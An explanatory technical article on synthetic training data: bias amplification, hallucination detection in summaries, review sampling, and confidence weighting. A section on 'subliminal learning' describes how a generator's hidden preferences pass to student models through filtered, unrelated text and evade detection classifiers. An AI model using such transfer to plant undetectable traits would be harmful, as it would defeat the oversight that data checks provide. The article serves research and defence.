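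Adding generated text made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's, for every kind of bias and every share of generated text. Recommended salaries rose for both men and women, but rose more for men in nearly all versions. The largest disparities in hiring came from the neutral prompt, so a team can't avoid the problem just by leaving gender out of its instructions.

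With the neutral prompt, Llama had written more biographies of women than of men in most of the professions, including software engineering. From those counts alone, one might have expected the model to improve for women. Li and colleagues suggest that the new text strengthened associations the model already had from its original training, but they didn't test this directly.

The total number of examples stayed fixed, so more generated text meant less real text. Some of the decline for women could come from losing real biographies. Separating the two effects would require another version with the same number of real examples removed and nothing added.

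The effect of cultural bias depended on the task. On tasks less related to the bias, such as general hate-speech detection, using 10 or 20% generated data usually improved performance. On closely related tasks, such as detecting misogyny or homophobia, performance fell even with small shares of generated data and kept falling as the share grew. Scores on a general benchmark could therefore improve while the model got worse for the people the bias concerns.

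Repeating the process increased the gender bias, even though Li and colleagues added new real biographies in each round. They mixed these with an equal amount of text from the neutral prompt. Over successive rounds, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model eventually became worse at identifying the professions of both.

GPT-4o-mini's bias shifted in the opposite direction. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 biographies with biased generated text, the model's recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. They suggest that its earlier training in fairness made it overcompensate, though this is a guess. Because of this reversal, a correction designed in advance for Llama could make GPT-4o-mini's bias worse.

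### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A generator can also pass on a trait that has nothing to do with the text it writes. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Then they removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the copy chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original did.

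Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect this when the generator and the student start as the same model. A simplified version is short. Suppose a small change $\Delta$ to the shared starting weights gave the generator its trait. For some input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The generator's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this is the same direction as the generator's change, we multiply the two:

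$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the generator's change, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers a single small step and a change to the generator's weights, so it explains only part of what happens when a prompt supplies the trait and training runs for thousands of steps.

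Gisler and colleagues ran the experiment closest to summarisation. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. Its instructions strictly required it to preserve the meaning. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a filter removed words related to the animal. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and another copy on paraphrases from a generator that had not been told to love an animal.

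The first copy named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than the second, and the eagle 11.1 points more often. The effect was 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, with no clear effect for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

In a further check, about 2% of the accepted paraphrases had changed the meaning, which seems too few to explain the result. Gisler and colleagues inspected some paraphrases by hand but did no systematic human check of their accuracy. Their significance tests covered variation between questions but not between training runs. The experiment is still worrying for summaries, because it suggests that even an accurate text can carry a preference in its word choice.

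That preference can be very hard to detect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much the owl instruction changed the probability of each word fragment in a text. On average, five fragments accounted for 67% of the total change. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a biased generator's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

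The strength of the effect varies widely. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it with Qwen2.5-7B. A student whose generator was told to love Donald Trump named him in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student whose generator had no such instructions. But Ministral-8B showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their generator favored.

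Small changes in the setup also affect how much of a trait appears in the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving generator, with a standard opening instruction before each example. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test began with the same instruction, in 13.0% when there was no instruction, and in 0.9% when the instruction was different. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. A test that uses a different opening instruction from training could therefore miss the trait almost completely.

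Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the explanation is broader than LoRA. A student trained on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving generator named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on. Penalties that keep a student's weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect. These figures come from the learning rate with the strongest transfer in each case, so they show what is possible more than what is typical.

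Feng and colleagues also found that more distinct examples strengthened the transfer, while repeating the same examples did not. More data helps a student average out random errors, but here it made a hidden preference easier to learn.

Sharing a base model is less necessary than the first experiments suggested. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that differed in starting weights, training data or design. They looked for students with a stronger preference than every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers.

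| Generator and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Preferences did transfer between different models, but the effect was usually small. Tang and colleagues also replaced the generator's lists with random numbers that matched only their frequencies. In Pythia, these kept 40 to 92% of the effect between identical models, so much of the preference can be transferred through how often a generator uses certain numbers, regardless of their order.

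Useful abilities can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a model to count letters in words, then had it answer ordinary, unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters, while a student trained on the original model's answers stayed at the original level. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences can also pass between models that process images, and can affect the words a student uses to explain its choices.

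For most projects in medical imaging or shopping, this is a smaller danger than ordinary errors. The hospital's student, for example, processes scans and doesn't start from the generator's weights. The risk is greater when the student is a language model from the same family as the generator, especially if a team has given the generator a personality or trained it further. If both are the same unmodified model with no special instructions, the student has no difference to pick up ($\Delta=0$ in the formula). If a team can choose its generator, it makes sense to use one from another family and keep its instructions plain.

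### Students that outperform their labels

Students can also do better than the text they learn from. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 was more accurate than its labels, and with a change to the training loss it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. They called this *weak-to-strong generalization*. GPT-4 probably already had most of the knowledge it needed, so even poor labels were enough to show it which task to perform.

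That explanation doesn't fit the students that find names, because they are much smaller than their generators. Only on NoiseBench did the student beat its generator, by 84.4 to 83.5. Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained students on labels from other sources, with these results:

| Source of labels | F1 of labels | F1 of student |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, NoiseBench | 63.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5, NoiseBench | 55.4 | 57.6 |
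| Automatic matching, NoiseBench | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| Automatic matching, OntoNotes | 75.9 | 69.6 |

The students gained most from the crowdworkers' labels. That would make sense if different workers missed different names, while automatic matching against a list misses the same name every time. But the labels were scored on the training text and the students on the test text, so a gap of a point or two means little.

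The experiments by Kim and colleagues in the previous section give a cleaner comparison. When the label errors were random, students were more accurate than their labels on all four datasets, by 1 to 15 percentage points. When the errors were GPT-4o-mini's own, students were more accurate than their labels on only one dataset, by less than a point.

More informative labels may help a student overtake its generator. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) analyses a generator that gives its two best guesses instead of one. Let $R_{c,c'}$ be the share of items in category $c$ that the labels behind the generator's own training put in category $c'$. In this theory, the generator is sure to be right only if the correct label leads every wrong one by a certain margin:

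$$R_{c,c}>R_{c,c'}+\text{margin}$$

A student trained on the generator's first guess needs the same margin, so it gains nothing. When the student is trained on two guesses, the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one, $R_{c,c}>R_{c,c'}$, which ensures that it is always one of the two. The student can then learn which guess is right from the pattern across many items. The theory assumes that error rates depend only on the category, so it may not hold when a generator mislabels a particular kind of item.

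A student also has an advantage when its own input contains the truth. The students in the name-finding study read the same sentences as their generator, so they could learn any pattern in its mistakes that was visible in those sentences. The hospital's generator reads notes, while the student gets scans. Suppose the generator misreads "r/o pneumonia", doctors' shorthand for ruling the disease out, as a diagnosis. If doctors use the phrase for all sorts of patients, the scans don't show which notes contained it. The student can still learn to recognise clear lungs if most of the summaries paired with those scans are correct, just as it could learn the right side when the thin notes came from all over the hospital.

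The overlap of about 80% may therefore be too high an estimate for a student with a different input, although none of these studies measured such a student. A different input also helps only with what it shows. A scan can correct a summary that puts fluid on the wrong side, but not one that gets the length of a cough wrong.

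## Checking and repairing summaries before training

Before training, the team has to find the errors that a student can't correct from the scans alone. Few teams can check every summary against its source, so it's more practical to run quick checks on all of them and save the slower checks for a sample, or for summaries that the quick checks flag.

In an invented example, a doctor's note reads, "Smoker, cough for two weeks. Effusion on X-ray, ?infection. CT chest please." The effusion is fluid around a lung, and "?infection" means a possible infection. The generator writes, "Smoker with a two-week cough and fluid around the right lung due to pneumonia." The summary adds that the fluid is on the right, which isn't in the note, and turns a possible infection into definite pneumonia.

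### Measuring the source

Word count is a poor guide to whether a source contains a particular detail, though it is the easiest check. A full page about a patient's knee may not mention which side is affected, while the three words "Large right effusion" do.

It's better to search the source for each item the summary has to include. If a summary contains "right" and the note has no "right", "R" or similar abbreviation, the side almost certainly came from the generator. The same search works for numbers, dates and drug names, and a computer can run it on a million notes in minutes. It would catch the invented side in the example, but not a "right" that the generator took from a sentence about the right knee. It's also little help in finding places where the summary dropped the note's hedging.

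It also helps to compare the lengths of summaries and their sources. A summary that is longer than its source probably contains additions, and summaries of nearly equal length from sources of very different lengths are a warning sign, as with Katalyst's enzymes. The team can also use these counts to sort its sources into thin and detailed ones, a division it will need when choosing a sample for people to read.

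Scores based on shared words, such as ROUGE, are easy to compute but less useful. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries from seven datasets. The word-overlap scores correlated weakly or even negatively with the ratings. This is unsurprising, because a summary that wrongly says "left" instead of "right" still shares nearly all its words with a correct one.

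### Asking the generator again

A generator that is guessing may guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. They sample several answers to the same question and group the answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges, so "fluid on the right" and "right-sided fluid" count as one answer. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest version, with $n$ answers and $|C_k|$ of them in group $k$, it is

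$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_k \frac{|C_k|}{n}\log\frac{|C_k|}{n}$$

The result is 0 when all the answers agree and $\log n$ when no two do. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models that don't output their probabilities.

A summary makes several claims at once, and two summaries of the same note may differ only because they mention different things. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to the generator several times. The hospital would include the note with each question. Suppose it asks ten times which side the fluid is on and gets "right" six times, "left" twice and "not stated" twice. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

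$$-0.6\ln 0.6-2\times 0.2\ln 0.2=0.95$$

If it asks for the cause of the fluid and gets "pneumonia" all ten times, the entropy is 0.

There is a simpler method that needs no questions. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, generate $m$ new texts from the same prompt and score each claim $s$ in the original by how strongly they support it:

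$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_e(y_j,s)$$

Here $p_e(y_j,s)$ is the probability, according to a model that judges implication, that the new text $y_j$ implies the claim. If six of ten new summaries clearly put the fluid on the right and the other four clearly don't, the claim scores about 0.6. On long factual answers, this method matched or outperformed more complicated ones, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

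One set of new summaries is enough to score every claim, but some of them may leave out a true claim, which lowers its score. Counting only contradictions avoids this, but then an invented claim that appears in just one summary can score well because the others don't mention its subject.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten samples per question across 30 combinations of models and tasks. They report AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. They withheld the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. This suggests that a good source prevents many arbitrary guesses, but it also means that they measured the 0.790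 on questions answered without a source, not on summaries of one.

Results for whole summaries are much worse. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods of detecting hallucinations, using five samples for those that need resampling. On a set of news summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56 across four models, and no method scored above 0.70. GPT-4o-mini produced the reference labels, one per summary, so labelling errors may have lowered all the scores.

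Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, explain one cause. Long texts nearly always differ in some detail, so each ends up in a group of its own. The entropy is then $\log n$ for every source, whether the texts almost agree or have nothing in common. Their alternative, called SNNE, skips the grouping and uses the similarity $r_{ij}$ between every pair of texts $i$ and $j$:

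$$\mathrm{SNNE}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ln\Big(\sum_{j}e^{r_{ij}/\tau}\Big)$$

For three summaries that all differ, with $\tau=1$ and a similarity of 1 between each summary and itself, semantic entropy is $\ln 3=1.10$ however much they differ. SNNE is −2.03 if each pair has a similarity of 0.9 and rises to −1.64, indicating more uncertainty, if each pair has a similarity of 0.2. SNNE outperformed semantic entropy on summarisation, translation and question answering. Its accuracy levelled off at around ten samples when the sampling was not too random. Nguyen and colleagues tested single-sentence outputs, so a team with longer summaries should still split them into claims.

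Generating ten extra summaries per source can take a lot of computing time. If CellWhisperer's million descriptions took 5,000 hours of GPU time, ten more of each would take about 50,000. A team could start with a few thousand sources to find out which kinds produce summaries that disagree most. It has to use random sampling for this check, even if it writes the final summaries with greedy decoding, because ten greedy summaries of the same source should be identical.

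### A generator that always makes the same guess

In the example, resampling caught the invented side but missed the invented pneumonia. A generator that writes "pneumonia" for every smoker with a cough has an entropy of 0 on that claim, as it would if the diagnosis were in the note. Entropy is also 0 for the clinic where every summary had "right". Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects arbitrary errors but doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. This is a serious gap for training, because consistent errors are the ones a student model is most likely to learn.

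Comparing repeated samples can fail to detect a guess even when the generator would sometimes guess differently. In the earlier example of a generator with a 90% prior probability for right-sided cases, the probability of "right" after the weak note was 92%, so ten samples would all have "right" about 43% of the time ($0.92^{10}$).

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors and errors that vary between samples. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC for self-consistent errors was never higher than 0.54.

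Larger models made far fewer errors that vary from sample to sample, but about as many, or slightly more, that repeat across samples. Replacing the generator with a larger model from the same family may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to find by resampling.

A different model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect errors from a model's internal activations. For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on the science questions, adding a second model's activations raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. But two models given the same sparse note may both choose the most common diagnosis, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it was on these factual questions.

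Rewording the input can expose guesses that depend on how the prompt is phrased. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paraphrased each question before sampling answers, which detected errors better than strong existing methods on two sets of questions. Rewording is unlikely to change a guess about a patient based on what is typical of smokers, because the patient is a smoker in every paraphrase.

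In a long summary, one fabrication may lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabrication in a run with those directly after it. The later ones were almost four times as numerous, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower. Once a summary mentions pneumonia, for example, a sentence about antibiotics may follow with little variation across samples. If one claim fails a check, it makes sense to check everything after it.

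### Checking each claim against the source

Claim checking compares a summary with its source instead of with other summaries, so a guess is no more likely to pass because several summaries repeat it. Usually, a language model splits the summary into claims that are each either true or false. A checking model then receives the source and one claim per request, and judges whether the source supports that claim. The summary passes only if the source supports every claim.

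The table shows the example summary after both checks, assuming that the checking model makes no mistakes.

| Claim | New summaries that support it (of 10) | Semantic entropy | Support in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient smokes | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| The cough has lasted two weeks | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| There is fluid around a lung | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| The fluid is on the right | 6 | 0.95 | None |
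| The cause is pneumonia | 10 | 0 | Only a possible infection |

The checking model needs a separate verdict for the last row, such as "stated more firmly than in the source". If it can answer only yes or no, it may accept "pneumonia" because the note mentions infection. Separate verdicts also show what to fix. *CHI* (2026) points out that a summary with three wrong names gets the same single score as one with three wrong numbers, even though they need different repairs.

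A checker has to compare a summary's claims with the source alone. Some well-known claim checkers were built to use other evidence. FActScore compares claims in biographies with Wikipedia, and SAFE searches the web. A web search would confirm that smokers with a cough and fluid around a lung often have pneumonia, but that isn't evidence that the patient in the source has it.

Claim checkers make mistakes too. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the best system had an average balanced accuracy of 71.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would give 50%. If a checker is right 71% of the time on both kinds, and 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it will catch about 36 of those 50 but also wrongly flag about 275 of the 950 supported claims. Only about one in nine flagged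 claims will be unsupported. That system used small models, and a current frontier model checking a short note should do better. A team can measure how much better by running its checker on a few hundred claims that people have already judged.

This check also can't find omissions, because it only covers what the summary contains. To find omissions, the team has to split the note into claims, select the ones that matter for the task, and check whether the summary includes them.

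### Comparing the summary with the scan

A summary can be faithful to a note that is wrong. If the doctor wrote "left" by mistake and the scan shows fluid on the right, only checking the summary against the scan will reveal the error. This check can also establish visible details that the note doesn't specify, such as which side the fluid is on.

The quickest way to check a text against its image is to embed both and measure their similarity, but a single score for the whole text is crude. In Ansari's study, summaries that had lost half their medical terms were almost as similar to the X-ray as the original reports. Checking each claim against the image separately is more informative, and Tencent does this in the captioning project described below.

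This requires a model that can already read chest scans, which is what the hospital is trying to build. An existing model may be good enough to detect fluid but not to tell pneumonia from other causes, so the team should use it only for findings they have tested it on. They also shouldn't use a student model trained on the unchecked summaries, because it may have learned the errors it is supposed to find.

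### How many summaries to read

People can read only a small part of the data, but a modest random sample gives a usable estimate of the error rate. Suppose reviewers check 200 summaries and find at least one error in 24 of them. The estimated rate is $p=24/200=12\%$, and an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=0.12\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{200}}=0.12\pm0.045$$

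or 7.5% to 16.5%. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, and 200 summaries say about as much about a million as about 10,000. The width of the interval depends on the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many summaries. To get to within two percentage points, the hospital would need to check about 1,000.

The formula fails when reviewers find no errors, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A good rule of thumb is then to use $3/n$ as the upper limit on the error rate. Finding no errors in a sample of 200 summaries is therefore still compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, or 15,000 summaries with errors in a million.

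Thin sources need their own sample. Suppose 10% of the hospital's notes are thin. A random sample of 200 will contain about 20 of them, and 12 of the 24 errors might be in the summaries of those 20. The error rate would be 60% for thin notes and less than 7% for the other 180, but with only 20 thin notes, the interval around the 60% is 39% to 81%.

If the hospital instead samples 100 thin notes and 100 detailed ones, it might find errors in 60 and 7. The interval for thin notes narrows to 50–70%. To estimate the overall rate, it has to weight each group by its real share:

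$$0.1\times60\%+0.9\times7\%=12.3\%$$

The margin on this figure is 4.6 percentage points, almost the same as before. Calculating the rate directly from the total errors, 67 out of 200, would give a badly inflated 34%. For the same amount of reading, the hospital gets a much better estimate for the notes that cause the most trouble. The same method works for other groups that might have their own errors, such as notes from a clinic with an unusual scanner.

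Reviewers should also record the direction of each error. If 12 summaries give the wrong side and 11 of those have "right" where the scan shows "left", the errors probably aren't random. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only 0.6% of the time. A dozen errors can reveal a strong bias, but they give only a rough estimate of the error rate.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

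The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers miss a fifth of the faulty summaries and raise no false alarms, the 24 they found imply a total of 30 in the sample, and the best estimate of the rate is 15%.

People tend to miss errors when they give one verdict for a whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four standard collections of human-labelled summaries. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence is, but the labels often fitted the average quality of the sentences better than that rule. The paper also examined summaries that people had labelled faithful even though five language models all flagged the same sentence. A reviewer confirmed that 61 of 78 such sentences contained real errors, with rates from 50 to 89% across the collections. Asking reviewers for a verdict on each claim should reduce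 this bias, because good claims can't then outweigh a bad one.

Detailed marking has its own problems. For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test to mark the exact words that were wrong in machine-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The researchers later reviewed 108 of these marks without knowing their source.

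| Verdict on the crowdworkers' marks | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Wrong category of error | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

Only 45% of the human marks were fully correct, about the same as for marks by language models (49.5%, on a sample that also included another task). Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Even the model marks that Kasner and colleagues judged correct shared, on average, only 24% of their characters with human marks of the same category.

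Each mark had just one reviewer, so some of these verdicts are also open to dispute. Even so, the study gives reason not to treat one person's labels as the truth. If a claim checker disagrees with a human reviewer, the reviewer may be wrong. For its gold sample, the hospital should have two doctors independently judge each claim against the note, and a third settle disagreements. It should keep "impossible to decide" as an answer, because forcing a verdict on an ambiguous note hides the ambiguity. Marking words in a summary can't show what the summary left out, so the doctors also need a separate list of what each summary should have included.

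### Repairing individual summaries

The safest repair is to delete an unsupported claim or replace it with a vaguer one, as in selective abstraction. The example would become "Smoker with a two-week cough and fluid around one lung, possibly due to infection," all of which is in the note.

A generator can also rewrite the summary in response to criticism. In LLM-ReSum, by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, a language model rates a summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and gives a short reason for each score. If any score falls below a threshold, the model uses those reasons to write a new version, and the process repeats up to a set limit. Factual accuracy improved by up to 33% on poor summaries and coverage by up to 39%, and human reviewers preferred the new version in 89% of cases.

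The loop has risks when the source contains little information. Asking for better coverage can lead the model to add material that isn't in the source, and if it adds pneumonia as the obvious diagnosis, it may approve that addition when it rates the summary. The hospital could use a different model for the ratings and drop the coverage score when the note is short.

### Repairing the generator

If the same errors turn up in thousands of summaries, it may be better to retrain the generator. At Tencent, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues did this for image captions in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They had GPT-4o split captions into visual details and check each detail against the image. In a sample of 1,000 captions from Recap-DataComp-1B, a public set of machine-written captions, only 29.7% contained no fabricated details, and about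 a quarter of all details were false.

The better generator started as Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images. GPT-4o wrote captions from web images and their titles, and was told to use a name from the title only if the image supported it. People then corrected obvious errors and removed irrelevant details, which left 43,408 captions for a first round of training.

The new generator then went through *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. It wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images. A checker made of two large models split each caption into details and tested them against the image. The best and worst captions formed a pair. Zhang and colleagues selected 218,000 pairs so that the better and worse captions had similar average lengths. Otherwise, the generator might have learned only that short captions contain fewer errors.

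The loss they used, called direct preference optimization, is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $x$ is the image, $y_w$ is the better caption and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability that the generator gives to a caption, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes. The loss falls as the better caption becomes more probable relative to the worse one, compared with where each started.

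When progress stalled, they had the improved generator write new captions, made another 139,000 pairs and continued training. On a separate test set, the share of captions without fabrication rose from 48.3% for the original 7B model to 77.9% after all the training, leaving 22.1% with at least one fabrication.

The share of clean captions can mislead when the captions differ in length. In Capfusion, another public set, 72.3% of captions were clean, close to the 73.9% from Tencent's model on the same images. But Capfusion's captions averaged only 2.6 details, compared with 6.9 for Tencent's model, and 14% of those details were false, compared with 5.4% for Tencent's. A team should report the error rate per claim as well as per summary.

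Like resampling, this method relies on differences between captions. If all eight contain the same false guess, the better caption contains it too, and training on the pair won't correct it. For the clinic where every summary has "right", the hospital would have to write or edit the better summaries itself.

### Did the repaired captions train better models?

Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of image-and-language model on 20 million captions from each of several sources, including *alt-text*, the short descriptions that websites attach to images. The table gives scores out of 100. In the recognition test, the models identify things such as landmarks, animals and food in photographs.

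| Training captions | Average on 15 tasks | Recognition test | Trained model's own captions without fabrication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web alt-text | 53.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B before retraining | 58.3 | 40.0 | 65.1 |
| Tencent's retrained generator | 59.4 | 43.8 | 73.9 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B (different images) | 52.1 | 29.7 | 33.8 |

Models trained on the retrained generator's captions scored 6.2 points higher on the 15 tasks than models trained on alt-text. Both used the same images, so this is good evidence that the new captions are better training text, but it doesn't show that removing fabrications caused the gain. Alt-text also tends to be short, uninformative and only loosely related to the image.

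Captions from the original Qwen2-VL-7B make a better comparison than alt-text. They already scored 5.2 points higher, so most of the gain came before any repair, and retraining added only about one point. One of the 15 tasks was the share of clean captions in the last column, which is very close to what the retraining targeted. Without that task, the gain from retraining is about half a point. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

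Retraining helped more on the recognition test, by 3.8 points. That may be due as much to the names the generator learned to take from image titles as to fewer fabrications. Separating the two effects would require captions from a generator that adds the names but hasn't had the preference training.

The last row gives a rough indication of how far errors carry over. When only 29.7% of the training captions were clean, the model wrote clean captions 33.8% of the time, about half as often as the other models. But Recap-DataComp-1B covers different images, and differences in caption length between the models could also affect the result, so the figures don't isolate the effect of fabrication.

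After a hospital repairs the model that writes its summaries, it should audit a fresh sample, not the summaries it used to guide the repair. If it finds errors in 12 of 200 new summaries, the measured error rate has fallen from 12% to 6%. The 95% confidence interval for that improvement runs from 0.4 to 11.6 percentage points, so the repair probably worked, but the improvement may be very small.

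## Training when some summaries are unreliable

Some summaries will still be wrong after checking and repair. The hospital won't know which, but it may have reason to doubt some of them because the note was short, a claim checker flagged the summary, or repeated summaries of the note disagreed. During training, it can give the doubtful summaries less weight, ignore parts of them, combine several versions, or leave them out.

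### Weighting captions of surgery

A *confidence weight* is a number that sets how much one summary counts in the loss. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Generated Text Empower Surgical Vision-Language Pre-training?*, used such weights to train SurgLIME, a model that matches surgical video to text. They turned 4,194 surgery videos from YouTube into about 54,000 clips of roughly five seconds each. Gemini 2.5 Flash captioned each clip with a paragraph covering the instruments, the tissues, the surgeon's actions, the lighting and the camera angle, and nobody checked these captions.

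To score a caption, Che and colleagues hide one word fragment at a time and have PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, predict it from the rest. The weight is the average probability that PubMedBERT gives to the hidden fragments:

$$c=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}P(w_k\mid \text{the rest of the caption})$$

where $L$ is the number of fragments. This weight then multiplies the pair's contrastive loss. Suppose one pair has a loss of 2.0 and a weight of 0.9, and another has a loss of 5.0 and a weight of 0.3. The weighted losses are 1.8 and 1.5, so the doubtful caption's share of the total falls from 71% to 45%.

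Che and colleagues tested whether SurgLIME could name the phase of an operation without training on labelled phases. The model compares the video with a written description of each phase and picks the closest. AutoLaparo contains 21 videos of hysterectomies, and Cholec80 contains 80 of gallbladder removals. Both datasets divide the operation into seven phases. SurgVLP, an earlier model, learned from surgeons' narrated lectures.

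| Model | AutoLaparo accuracy (%) | AutoLaparo F1 | Cholec80 accuracy (%) | Cholec80 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8.0 | 4.8 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| SurgVLP | 10.0 | 7.2 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| SurgLIME without weights | 13.4 | 10.1 | not reported | not reported |
| SurgLIME | 18.1 | 11.2 | 33.0 | 8.7 |

Weighting raised accuracy on AutoLaparo from 13.4% to 18.1%. Guessing uniformly among the seven phases would give about 14%, so the unweighted model was no better than guessing and the weighted one was only slightly better. With so few videos and no error bars, the difference could be due to chance.

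The results on Cholec80 are weaker than the accuracy suggests. A model that always named the same phase and was right 33% of the time would have an average F1 of about 7 across the seven phases. SurgLIME's was 8.7, so it probably named one or two common phases most of the time.

Che and colleagues conclude that reducing the weight of hallucinations is critical, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of doing so from other effects of uneven weights. A useful control would shuffle the same weights among the captions. If the shuffled weights helped as much, the scores wouldn't be identifying bad captions.

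### A score that ignores the video

PubMedBERT scores each caption without the video, so its score measures how predictable the caption is, not whether it is true. In the summary "smoker with a two-week cough and fluid around the right lung due to pneumonia", the invented diagnosis is easy to predict from the other words. A rare but correct diagnosis would be harder to predict and get a lower weight. If fluid is more common on the right, a correct "left" may score slightly lower than a wrong "right".

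Averaging over the whole caption also hides individual errors. If a caption has 60 fragments and the probability of one falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the weight drops by only about 0.013. The other 59 fragments, including any stock phrases about the lighting, influence the weight far more than the wrong one does.

The weight also reduces only part of a doubtful caption's influence. It lowers how strongly training pulls the caption's own video toward the caption, but when the loss matches videos to captions, the caption still has its full effect as a wrong answer for the other videos.

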